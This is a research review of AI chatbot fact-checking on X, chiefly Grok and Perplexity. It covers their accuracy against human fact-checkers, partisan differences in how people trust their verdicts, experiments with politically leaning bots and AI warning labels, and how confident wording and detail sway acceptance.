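On the social network X, people can ask a chatbot to fact-check someone else's post, and the answer appears publicly underneath. Two bots took such requests in 2025: Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, from the AI search company of the same name. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests between February and September 2025. In their survey experiment, the bots' checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, but responses split by party when participants knew that a check came from Grok.

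### How a ruling appears

X users who doubt a post can reply to it, tag Grok or Perplexity and ask a question. The bot replies in the same thread, where anyone reading it can see the answer. X made Grok available to all users in this way in March 2025. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok over the next six months.

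Grok answers quickly, but usually to a small audience. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X and found a median wait of 2.68 minutes. By early 2026 the median was 59 seconds, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which used a sample of 47,899 requests. The median reply in the earlier sample had 44 views and no likes, so a typical answer reaches the person who asked and a few others in the thread.

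Wack and Warren found that 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. When an answer contains little besides the verdict, it is hard for readers to follow Lange's advice to treat an AI verdict as one reason among several.

Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Bobek and colleagues found that 17.8% were requests to verify something, but they sampled all languages over a shorter period and had an AI model sort the messages by purpose, so the two shares are not directly comparable. A September 2026 revision of the paper by Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite, slightly changes the number of fact-check requests, to 1,555,275. Both the original and revised counts work out at roughly 7,000 a day. In March 2026, Mantzarlis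 reported in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of users were asking Grok for fact-checks every day, although that number may include other languages.

### Who asks, and about whose posts

The requests mainly concern politics, economics and current events, and the two bots attract different people. In posts announcing the paper, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. He saw this as the first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". However, the Democratic lean toward Perplexity is much weaker than the Republican lean toward Grok, so the figures fall some way short of showing two separate camps.

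Republican and Democratic users alike asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have a post questioned. Grok and Perplexity also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier research using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern. Grok's result is notable given who owns and uses it.

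These ratings apply only to posts that somebody questioned, so they don't give the error rate of Republican posts in general. The bots and the fact-checkers also aren't fully independent of each other. Mantzarlis notes that Grok relies on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. If those sources leaned one way, a bot that relied on them would probably lean the same way. Still, the pattern is evidence against the simple idea that Grok gives its Republican users the verdicts they want.

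Grok judges questioned posts to be true about as often as false. Wack and Warren looked at its responses to questions about 24,439 posts in January and February 2026. It called 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to rule on 2.1%. Grok therefore confirms true posts far more readily than ChatGPT did in the headline experiment, so it may be able to help where ChatGPT could not.

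### How often the bots are right

Renault and colleagues compared the two bots with each other on posts that both had rated, and with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| One fact-checker and another | 64.0% |

In 13.6% of cases the bots contradicted each other, one calling a claim true and the other false. In the remaining third, they differed more mildly. If a claim is either true or false, one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the bots' average rate of outright error on these posts was at least 6.8%. The real rate was probably higher, because two bots that read the same web pages can make the same mistake.

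Agreement was similar in more recent data. Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model 400 requests on which Grok had ruled true or false in early 2026. The model reached a clear answer on 355 and agreed with Grok on 82% of those. In the 2025 data, agreement is at most 79% when the milder differences are excluded. The two samples differ in other ways, but they suggest that when both bots give a clear verdict, they contradict each other about one time in five.

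The professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so even an excellent checker would often have differed from them. Grok's 54.5% agreement with them therefore does not mean that it was wrong about the other 45.5%. The fairer measure is the shortfall from 64%, which was 9.5 points for Grok and 6.3 for Perplexity, both statistically significant. Because much of the disagreement comes from posts on which the professionals themselves would split, 54.5% also cannot serve as p, the share of right verdicts, in the accuracy formula given earlier.

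The shortfall does not seem to be a limit of the technology. When the researchers sent the posts to Grok-4 through xAI's API, it agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, according to Rand, as often as they agreed with each other. Grok-4 may have been a better model than the one behind the public bot, or the bot may have worked under tighter limits. Wack and Warren report that the September 2026 revision uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, and that Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Over a large number of posts, Grok's rulings are about as informative as one fact-checker's opinion, or somewhat less so.

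### Contradictory rulings in wartime

Averages like these don't show how badly a bot can do on a single new story. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025, nearly half of which dealt with misinformation and verification. One AI-generated video, supposedly showing Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok, but when he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him.

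Other users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. It told one person that strikes had damaged the airport and another that they had not, sometimes within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a real missile attack on the airport the month before. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and a few cited a caption reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

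Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed the claim that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If we pick two replies from that period at random, there is a 43% chance that exactly one confirms the claim (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). The answer people got therefore depended largely on luck. Participants in the puzzle experiments saw only one answer, but a reader who scrolled through this thread could have found conflicting replies from Grok.

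Unlike ChatGPT in the headline experiment, Grok had access to current news, which sometimes led to wrong answers. When users asked about another fabricated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate reports from outlets such as CNN and CBS News that Iran had struck Israel. The reports made the video plausible but did not establish whether it was genuine.

Grok did better with the airport video after a Community Note corrected it. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and did so 67 times, although some replies still treated the footage as real. It was also rightly cautious when a joke that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, safe in Israel, circulated as news. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the story.

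The next war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli attacks on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok again missed some manipulated material, but that it also drew on Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. Many concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in Minab. Posts claimed that footage of the aftermath came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated that finding to people who asked.

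ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned its own service, so its data cannot show how often Grok was right about the war. But the data and the airport video suggest that Grok's reliability on breaking news depends heavily on whether a person has already published a fact-check that it can find. Usually no one has in the first hours, when many people ask. Mantzarlis considers Grok's verdicts more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting any single verdict on a fast-moving story.

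### A request is not a belief

These counts don't measure how many people believed the answers, because a request on X doesn't reveal what a person thought before or after the verdict. Someone who asks whether a post is true may half believe it or be certain it is false. Bobek and colleagues found that 77% of the users in their data had asked Grok only once. Those users might have been satisfied, disappointed or merely curious. The figure might also mean very little, since a random sample of Grok's replies will catch many regular users only once.

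Some requests are not really questions. Wack and Warren had an AI model read each request alongside the post it was about, and the model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues set aside only about 5% of answers as humorous. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a few words, since a worried reader and someone mocking the post's author can both write "Is this true?" *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations with Grok on X, also includes users who only wanted to provoke the bot or perform for an audience.

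Other people ask in order to win an argument. Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of all messages to Grok as debate, where the user was challenging someone's view or looking for supporting arguments. The share was 10.3% among people who had asked once and 18.6% among those who had asked more often. Correcting someone through Grok can also help users avoid personal attacks. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared corrections that people made themselves with corrections they made by calling on Grok. In a sample of 100, personal attacks followed 72% of the human corrections and none of the Grok corrections.

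Someone who calls on Grok for this purpose has usually made up their mind. If the verdict suits them, they will quote it. If it doesn't, they can ignore it or ask again, and asking again under the airport video would often have produced a different answer. Their final view may therefore match the verdict even though the verdict didn't change it. The people who might change their minds are the opponent and the onlookers, and the field data contain even less about them.

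The same uncertainty affects the partisan pattern. A Democrat who asks about a Republican's post may want evidence to use against it. A Republican who asks about the same post may be checking an ally's claim before repeating it, or may hope Grok will support it. All of these requests count equally toward the total for Republican posts. DeVerna and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they let participants choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks, but they knew what those participants believed at the end.

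### When people know the check comes from Grok

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Participants saw fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity, and the researchers varied whether participants were told which model had written them. The fact-checks moved participants' beliefs toward the verdict and made those beliefs more accurate overall. The researchers described the effects as similar in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking.

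*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 14,000 Americans judged true and false headlines. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false ones by nearly 28% compared with a group that saw no labels. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a false headline without a label, 29 would still believe it with one. Most of those who would have believed it still do, so even a good result for fact-checking falls well short of the acceptance rates in the puzzle experiments.

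The result is still better than ChatGPT's in the headline experiment, most likely because Grok and Perplexity can search for recent news. The two experiments also used different posts and measures of belief, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from better verdicts.

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok also divided sharply by party, and Republicans use Grok more, which suggests that Republicans moved further toward its verdicts than Democrats did. Musk's politics are a likely reason, since he spent heavily on Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign.

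This comes close to the test of deference described at the start, because a Grok check contains the same verdict and reasons whether or not people know Grok wrote it. If the parties diverge only when they see the name, the divergence comes from what people think of Grok. Part of their response is therefore deference, or a refusal to defer, rather than a reaction to the reasons in the check.

Such a split can leave the average effect unchanged. Suppose a fact-check that doesn't name its source moves both Republicans and Democrats 10 points toward the verdict. Once people know the fact-check is Grok's, Republicans might move 13 points and Democrats 7. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average is still 10, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the name had no effect. The earlier experiments on AI labels reported mostly average effects, so similar splits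 could have gone unnoticed.

Other evidence supports the idea that perceived politics is responsible. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who had first read that the chatbot was biased against their party changed their minds less than those who had read something neutral. The experimenters introduced the suspicion of bias themselves, so they could be confident that it caused the difference. People's existing opinions of Grok, by contrast, may concern its accuracy or its owner as well as its politics.

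Democrats and Republicans responded differently only to the bot with a political reputation, which suggests that people judge particular chatbots much as they judge particular newspapers. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study, forthcoming in *MIS Quarterly*, in which politics strongly affected whether human and AI fact-checks changed people's minds. Jason Thatcher, one of its authors, suggests that conservatives trust human checkers because they are familiar, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. That alone would not explain the split between the parties here, because Democrats would then have responded more strongly than Republicans to both bots.

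A sample of this size could have missed a small partisan split over Perplexity, so the result does not prove that there is none. Many participants may also have known too little about Perplexity to hold a partisan opinion of it. In that case, its advantage over Grok could disappear if it became better known or if politicians began to attack it.

People who have good evidence that a source favors the other side can reasonably discount its verdicts, particularly those that help that side. But the field data suggest that Democrats who distrust Grok as pro-Republican have misjudged it, because it rated Republican posts inaccurate more often than Democratic ones. Democrats who dismissed all its verdicts would throw out many that went against Republicans.

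Grok's name is always visible on X, so the condition in which party mattered is the one that applies there. The person who asks for a fact-check can choose a bot they trust, but the poster and the other people in the thread have no say in the choice. A Democrat whose claim is disputed may therefore be asked to accept a verdict from Grok after a Republican chose it to settle the dispute.

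## Left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots check the same news

People's responses to a fact-check split by party once they know it comes from Grok, but the name may remind them of Grok's owner and its mistakes as well as its politics. To isolate the effect of politics, He, Horne and Nevo built two chatbots from the same model, one leaning left and one leaning right. Both bots moved people's trust in political headlines toward their verdicts, even when the verdicts were wrong. Whether the bot shared the user's politics made little difference.

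### How the bots worked

Both bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web for evidence. One could use only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect its side's views. Both also had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes when possible, which helped keep them accurate. The left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate than the right-leaning one, particularly on true headlines (88–91% correct versus 80–86%).

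Every answer opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and participants could then ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. In Study 1, the researchers assigned bots to 412 Americans. In Study 2, another 293 people each chose one bot and used it to check all eight of their headlines. Everyone rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after consulting a bot.

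This design shows how much each person's opinion changed, which the experiment with ChatGPT's checks could not. Its weakness is that asking the same question twice may encourage people to show that they listened to the chatbot's answer.

Half of the headlines were false, and all were less than about six months old. A separate group of 356 people rated how good each one would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. The researchers discarded the headlines rated near neutral, then drew equal numbers of true and false headlines favoring each side.

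They measured political congruence as a distance, where zero means a perfect match:

distance from the bot = |P − B|

distance from the headline = |P − H|

P is the participant's politics on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and B is where the participant placed the bot on that scale. Someone who is slightly liberal and sees the bot as moderate is one step away from it. H is the headline's average rating, converted from a five-point scale to a seven-point one, so the old midpoint of 3 becomes 4.

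B measures how distant people felt from the bot, so it doesn't depend only on which bot they used. Most people could tell which way a bot leaned, but the distances they reported to bots on their own side and on the other side overlapped a good deal.

### Right, wrong and undecided verdicts

The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 (bot assigned) | Study 2 (bot chosen) |
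|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People partly resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines. In Study 1, a bot that wrongly called a false headline true moved trust 58% as far as one that correctly called it false (0.45 points versus 0.78). In Study 2, it moved trust 32% as far. People hardly resisted wrong verdicts on true headlines, which moved trust 103% as far as correct ones in Study 1 and 94% as far in Study 2.

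People trusted true headlines more to begin with, which complicates this comparison. Their trust had further to fall after a verdict of "false", and this could hide some resistance to the verdict. The result for false headlines is stronger for the same reason. Trust in them started lower and had more room to rise, yet a verdict of "true" raised it at most half as much as it raised trust in true headlines.

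One likely explanation is that a false story often contains something implausible, which readers can still notice after a chatbot calls the story true. When a chatbot calls a true story false, the story usually has no comparable feature that shows readers it is true. This would fit Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are better at recognizing false news than true news.

Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzle answers would be wrong, but in these studies the errors were ones the bots happened to make. The misjudged headlines were probably harder than average, and the web may have contained convincing evidence for the wrong verdict. Participants who changed their minds after reading that evidence were not necessarily deferring to the bot. Wrong verdicts were also rare. The published test statistics imply that the averages for wrong verdicts are based on roughly 130 to 140 ratings each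 in Study 1 and 50 to 80 in Study 2.

Verdicts of "unverifiable" were rarer still, and each of their averages in the table is probably based on no more than about a hundred ratings. Such small samples may be why the effect on true headlines changed direction between the studies. Trust in false headlines fell in both studies, so on balance people seem to have taken "unverifiable" as a mild warning. But in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

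The two experiments also found different effects from correct verdicts. ChatGPT's checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas these bots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. Part of the reason is that the older ChatGPT confirmed only 15% of the true headlines. He, Horne and Nevo also point out that their participants talked to a live chatbot about recent news, while participants in the earlier experiment saw screenshots of ChatGPT's replies.

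The benefit of such a bot depends on how often it is right. Suppose it always gives a definite verdict and is right 90% of the time. Based on Study 1's averages, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.74 points (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96) and trust in false ones would fall by 0.66 (0.9 × 0.78 − 0.1 × 0.45), widening the gap between them by 1.4 points. If the bot were right only half the time, the gain on true headlines would disappear. People might come to trust such a bot less, but within eight headlines they would have little chance to find out how unreliable it was.

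### Where political distance mattered

In Study 1, perceived politics affected the result in one situation, when a bot that seemed politically distant from the reader checked a true headline that was also distant. For example, when a conservative reads a true headline that is good for Democrats, their trust rises less if a strongly liberal bot confirms it than if a more moderate bot does.

In the researchers' statistical model, each extra step of distance from the bot altered the change in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline). This is about zero for a headline two steps away and −0.16 for one five steps away. For the headline five steps away, replacing a bot one step away with one four steps away would lower the change in trust by almost half a point, or about half the average rise. Few cases are that extreme, and a straight-line model can be misleading for those that are.

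The researchers also grouped the bots as close, middling or distant. For politically distant true headlines that the bots had judged correctly, the only significant difference was that bots that seemed to be on the other side were at a disadvantage compared with middling ones. Bots that seemed to be allies had no clear advantage.

Even this result may not be entirely due to the bot. A moderate can be at most three steps from any bot, while someone at the end of the scale can be six steps away, so large distances partly reflect how partisan the person is. An unwelcome verdict may also have made a bot seem more partisan. Comparing bots by the leaning the researchers gave them avoids both problems. By that measure, bots on the user's own side raised trust in true headlines more, and the difference was statistically significant but tiny. In random pairs of ratings, one from each group, the bot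 on the user's side would have produced the larger rise only 11 percentage points more often than the smaller one.

Political distance from the chatbot made no detectable difference on false headlines, though one would expect people to resist when the other side's chatbot debunks a story they like. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 216 people, in which the fact-checkers were not presented as AI. Some participants read that the checker leaned liberal and often labeled conservative politicians' statements false, while others read the reverse.

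Without a warning, participants rated the accuracy of false headlines that favored their own side at 4.24 out of 7 on average. With a warning, the average was 2.64 if the checker shared their politics and 2.81 if it didn't, and the difference between the two checkers was not significant. For false headlines that favored the other side, only the checker from that side lowered ratings significantly, from 2.38 to 1.81. A warning may be more believable when a liberal checker debunks a story that helps liberals, because the checker has no obvious motive to mislead. But Lee and colleagues attached warnings only to false headlines, so their experiment can't test the one case where He, Horne and Nevo found that distance mattered.

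The political leaning of the sources an AI cites can matter in a similar way. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict. The verdict corrected beliefs better when it cited a source from the reader's own side to debunk a story that favored that side. Like the liberal checker in the previous experiment, such a source goes against its own political interest.

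### Which bot people chose

In Study 2, most liberals and conservatives chose the chatbot that shared their politics, but liberals did so more often. The left bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right bot attracted 64.2% of conservatives. On X, by contrast, Republicans prefer Grok more strongly than Democrats prefer Perplexity. But X users choose between well-known products, whereas the study's participants saw a description of each bot with examples of the news outlets it used. Some moderates and conservatives may have preferred the left bot's outlets.

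Because most people chose a bot close to their own views, Study 2 provides little evidence about how they would have responded to the other one. Trust changed slightly more after correct verdicts than it did in Study 1, but the two studies had different participants, so choosing the bot may not explain the difference.

Both bots judged most headlines correctly, so people who chose the one that shared their politics still encountered unwelcome facts. The right-leaning bot was somewhat more likely to be wrong. This matters most for true headlines, because a wrong verdict of "false" lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it.

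In Study 2, liberals and conservatives also came to differ in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. The two groups had similar trust in these headlines before consulting a bot, but after the bots correctly confirmed them, conservatives trusted the headlines slightly less than liberals did. He, Horne and Nevo suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites may partly explain such differences, since both bots had to cite those sites. If so, even a bot designed for conservatives lost some influence by citing sources they distrust.

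### When people hear that a chatbot is biased

Political bias mattered more when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about it in advance. Participants discussed a mistaken belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT over three rounds. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. In this group, 22.1% abandoned the belief completely, compared with 34.4% of those who received no warning.

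The strong warning mentioned the possible political leanings of OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from the other party. A milder warning that said only that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's sources reduced persuasion by nearly as much (23%). The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. People who read the strong warning also wrote more and argued harder, so they did not just ignore the chatbot.

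This effect is much larger than the overall difference between bots on the user's side and bots on the other side, but the two experiments are compatible. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the chatbot was biased against them, while He, Horne and Nevo gave people bots whose leanings were less conspicuous and whose verdicts mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. DiGiuseppe and Robison also had ChatGPT try to talk people out of a belief they had just stated, and many people care more about such a belief than about a passing headline. Even after the strong warning, nearly three-quarters of the persuasion remained.

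An experiment on political decisions also suggests that people often follow a chatbot whose politics they don't share. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes how Democrats and Republicans made decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or ordinary version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties were more likely to lean toward the bias of the chatbot they had used. Because these decisions have no correct answer, the experiment shows that the chatbots influenced people but not that people relied on them too much.

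### "AI" and "human" labels

Much of the research on party and AI fact-checking tests short labels rather than chatbots. Participants see a post with a notice that an AI system or a human checker has found it false. The results conflict on whether AI labels have an advantage mainly among progressives or among conservatives.

Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher tested 370 social media users in the United States and Britain with news from 2020 and 2022. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. Shan (2024) adds in his dissertation, *ONLINE MISINFORMATION AND FACT-CHECKING*, that this advantage of AI checks among progressives could be larger when the person posting the news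 had a high reputation.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 Americans false posts with warnings from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the social media platform. Among people who distrusted news organizations, the AI warnings worked better than all the others. This was because the AI warnings worked about equally well whether or not people trusted the news, while the other three worked less well on those who distrusted it. Political leaning made no significant difference.

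Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* studied only Republicans. In September 2025, 1,450 of them scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed in which other Republicans endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them misleading. Without a label, participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the misleading posts. AI labels lowered that by 2.3 points and labels from other users by 2.1. Labels from fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0, which was not significant. These figures leave out participants who engaged with nothing, but AI labels still reduced engagement more than fact-checkers' labels when Hegemann included them.

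Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, also found that conservatives responded more to machines than to people. Labels attributed to an algorithm reduced their belief in false conservative posts more than labels attributed to a community of users did.

| Experiment | People | AI label compared with | Measure | Where AI had the advantage |
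|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan | 370, US and UK | Human checkers | Belief and engagement | Progressives |
| Jia and colleagues | Social media users | Community of users | Perceived accuracy | Conservatives, on conservative posts |
| Horne | 2,049, US | Fact-checkers, users, platform | Trust | People who distrust news organizations |
| Hegemann | 1,450 US Republicans | Fact-checkers | Likes, shares and comments | Republicans (the only group tested) |

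In 2020, *Effects of Credibility Indicators on Social Media News Sharing Intent* tested warnings from AI and three other sources on about 1,500 people, according to NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news*. Hegemann notes that the AI warnings made Republicans more willing to share false headlines. In her own experiment five years later, AI labels reduced Republicans' engagement. Timing is an obvious explanation for the difference, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and made AI familiar to many more people. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users.

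But timing cannot explain everything, because Jia and colleagues found that algorithm labels worked well on conservatives before ChatGPT existed, in the same period as the news Shan and colleagues used.

The label that AI is compared with may matter more. An AI label can do better because people trust AI or because they distrust the alternative. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side, so Republicans didn't need to trust AI much for an AI label to do better among them. Thatcher's view that conservatives trust human checkers is compatible with this if conservatives trust people in general but distrust fact-checking organizations.

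The choice of posts may also explain part of the conflict. Hegemann's misleading posts all came from the participants' own side, and Jia and colleagues found the advantage among conservatives only for conservative posts. A supposedly neutral machine may help most when people would otherwise dismiss a correction as an attack by opponents. Shan and his colleagues used posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, and varied the reputation of the source. Conservatives relied heavily on that reputation, so they may have paid less attention to who had checked the post.

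Two further experiments fit the idea that AI labels weaken partisan resistance. Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor showed people false posts blaming one party for its conduct on issues such as climate change and COVID-19, then corrections from scientists or AI. The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* reports that partisan bias had less influence on how people judged the AI corrections. Myojung Chung and colleagues tested 645 Americans, who were less inclined to defend their existing opinions when labels came from AI or a crowd than when they came from human experts, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations.

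Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found a similar contrast among 1,000 people. ChatGPT's credibility ratings had a fairly uniform effect across the political spectrum, while people discounted labels from the news service Ground News on headlines that didn't match their politics. The evidence is weaker because Ground News's labels described political bias, while ChatGPT's described accuracy. Participants may have discounted the Ground News labels because those labels didn't show whether a headline was true.

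Other people have reasons both to prefer AI and to distrust it. *When an AI Says It Is False* describes an experiment in which 291 Americans saw posts flagged by a human or an AI checker. Participants assumed AI was objective and accurate but thought it lacked human judgment. Mengqi Liao, the first author, told Penn State that the two views offset each other. Small changes in how an experiment presents the AI could therefore shift the result in either direction.

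Chance could also explain these results. Shan and his colleagues spread 370 people over two experiments, each with 12 combinations of checker, reputation and politics, so a difference between progressives and conservatives could easily be unstable. Horne's sample was larger but had only 418 conservatives and 1,108 liberals, which made a partisan difference hard to detect. The best-supported reading is that AI labels do relatively well among people who distrust the alternatives, many of whom, in the United States, are Republicans.

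The disputed differences are also small. On a scale converted to five points, the AI label in Horne's experiment reduced trust in false posts by about 0.3 points, only 0.05 more than the fact-checkers' label. The chatbots reduced trust in false headlines by about 0.8 points when they correctly judged the headlines false. The gap between labels and chatbots is approximate, because the experiments used different headlines and only the chatbot studies asked people to rate the same headline twice. But a label is easy to overlook. Horne's participants correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. People who consulted a chatbot received a verdict and an explanation, and could question both.

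## How confident wording, detail and evidence change acceptance

Wu and colleagues varied how detailed and how confident a chatbot's answers were. People moved furthest toward the AI's view after detailed answers in a plain tone, with neither hedges nor claims of certainty. The AI made no factual errors, so the experiment can't show whether a cautious tone helps people catch mistakes, which depends on whether the AI hedges more often when it is wrong.

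### Three tones and two levels of detail

The 304 participants, all in the United States, each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from a Reddit debating forum. They rated each one on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-written answer. On opinions, the AI backed the participant's first view half the time and opposed it the other half. On facts, it always gave the right answer, although participants did not know this.

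Brief answers contained one fact and one source. Detailed answers contained at least two of each, along with statistics. The researchers varied the tone by having the model add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" without changing the content. One claim was about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. The low-confidence answer below comes from the experiment, and the other two are illustrations that follow the same rules.

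| Tone | Brief answer |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (Source: Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016)." |
| Medium confidence | It was Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (same source). |
| High confidence | It was undoubtedly Rio de Janeiro, Brazil (same source). |

For the analysis, the researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so positive numbers mean "true" or "agree" and negative numbers mean the opposite. Let x₁ be the first rating and x₂ the second, and let a be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then

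belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

If the AI rejects a claim and a participant moves the slider from 60 to 20, their rating goes from +10 to −30. This counts as both a switch and a 40-point shift toward the AI.

Agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0% on facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% on opinions. Across both tasks, when people's first rating opposed the AI, they switched to agree with it about 48% of the time. The participants may have been unusually receptive, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the facts right. With an AI that was always right, that rule would mostly remove people who resisted it.

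The table shows how tone affected the results. The last column uses the paper's counts of how often people moved away from the AI's position.

| Tone | Average shift toward the AI (points) | How much people felt the AI influenced them (0–100) | Moved away from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 10.6 | 57 | 22.7% |
| Medium confidence | 15.6 | 63 | 17.6% |
| High confidence | 13.2 | 62 | 17.5% |

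Detailed answers shifted beliefs about 4 points more on average than brief ones. Detail also multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4, and using a plain tone instead of a hedged one multiplied them by about 2.1. If someone had a 40% chance of switching after a brief, hedged answer, either change alone would raise it to about 60%. Very confident answers shifted beliefs more than hedged ones, but they did not significantly increase switches. Wu and colleagues suspect that an overconfident tone puts people off.

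The experiment compared the plain and the very confident answers with the hedged ones, but not with each other. It is therefore good evidence that hedges weaken an answer, but weaker evidence that strong claims of certainty do worse than a plain statement. However, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, also found that participants relied even more on plain answers than on ones with phrases like "it is definitely". Models usually leave out both hedges and strong claims of certainty unless asked for them, so their default tone seems to be about the most persuasive one available.

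Extra facts and sources are reasons to believe an answer, so people who are persuaded by them are not necessarily deferring to the AI. Changing "it might be" to "it was" only makes the AI seem surer, without adding any evidence about Rio. Anyone who is persuaded by that change is relying on the AI's judgment of its own accuracy.

### Prior conviction and misread answers

People who felt strongly at the start moved less. This is partly because someone who rates a claim at 95 can move only 5 points further when the AI agrees. However, strong conviction also made people less likely to switch sides, which this limit doesn't explain. Tone and detail mattered most for people whose first rating was within 25 points of the middle.

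People moved further on facts (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9), and their odds of switching on opinions were about a fifth of their odds on facts. Disputed political claims probably fall in between, since they have an answer but people often treat them as opinions.

After each answer, participants said which side they thought the AI had taken, and they were wrong 9.8% of the time. In the factual task, the AI answered a related question instead of ruling "true" or "false", so participants had to compare its answer with the claim themselves. Misreadings were about equally common in all three tones, and more common among people who were initially unsure.

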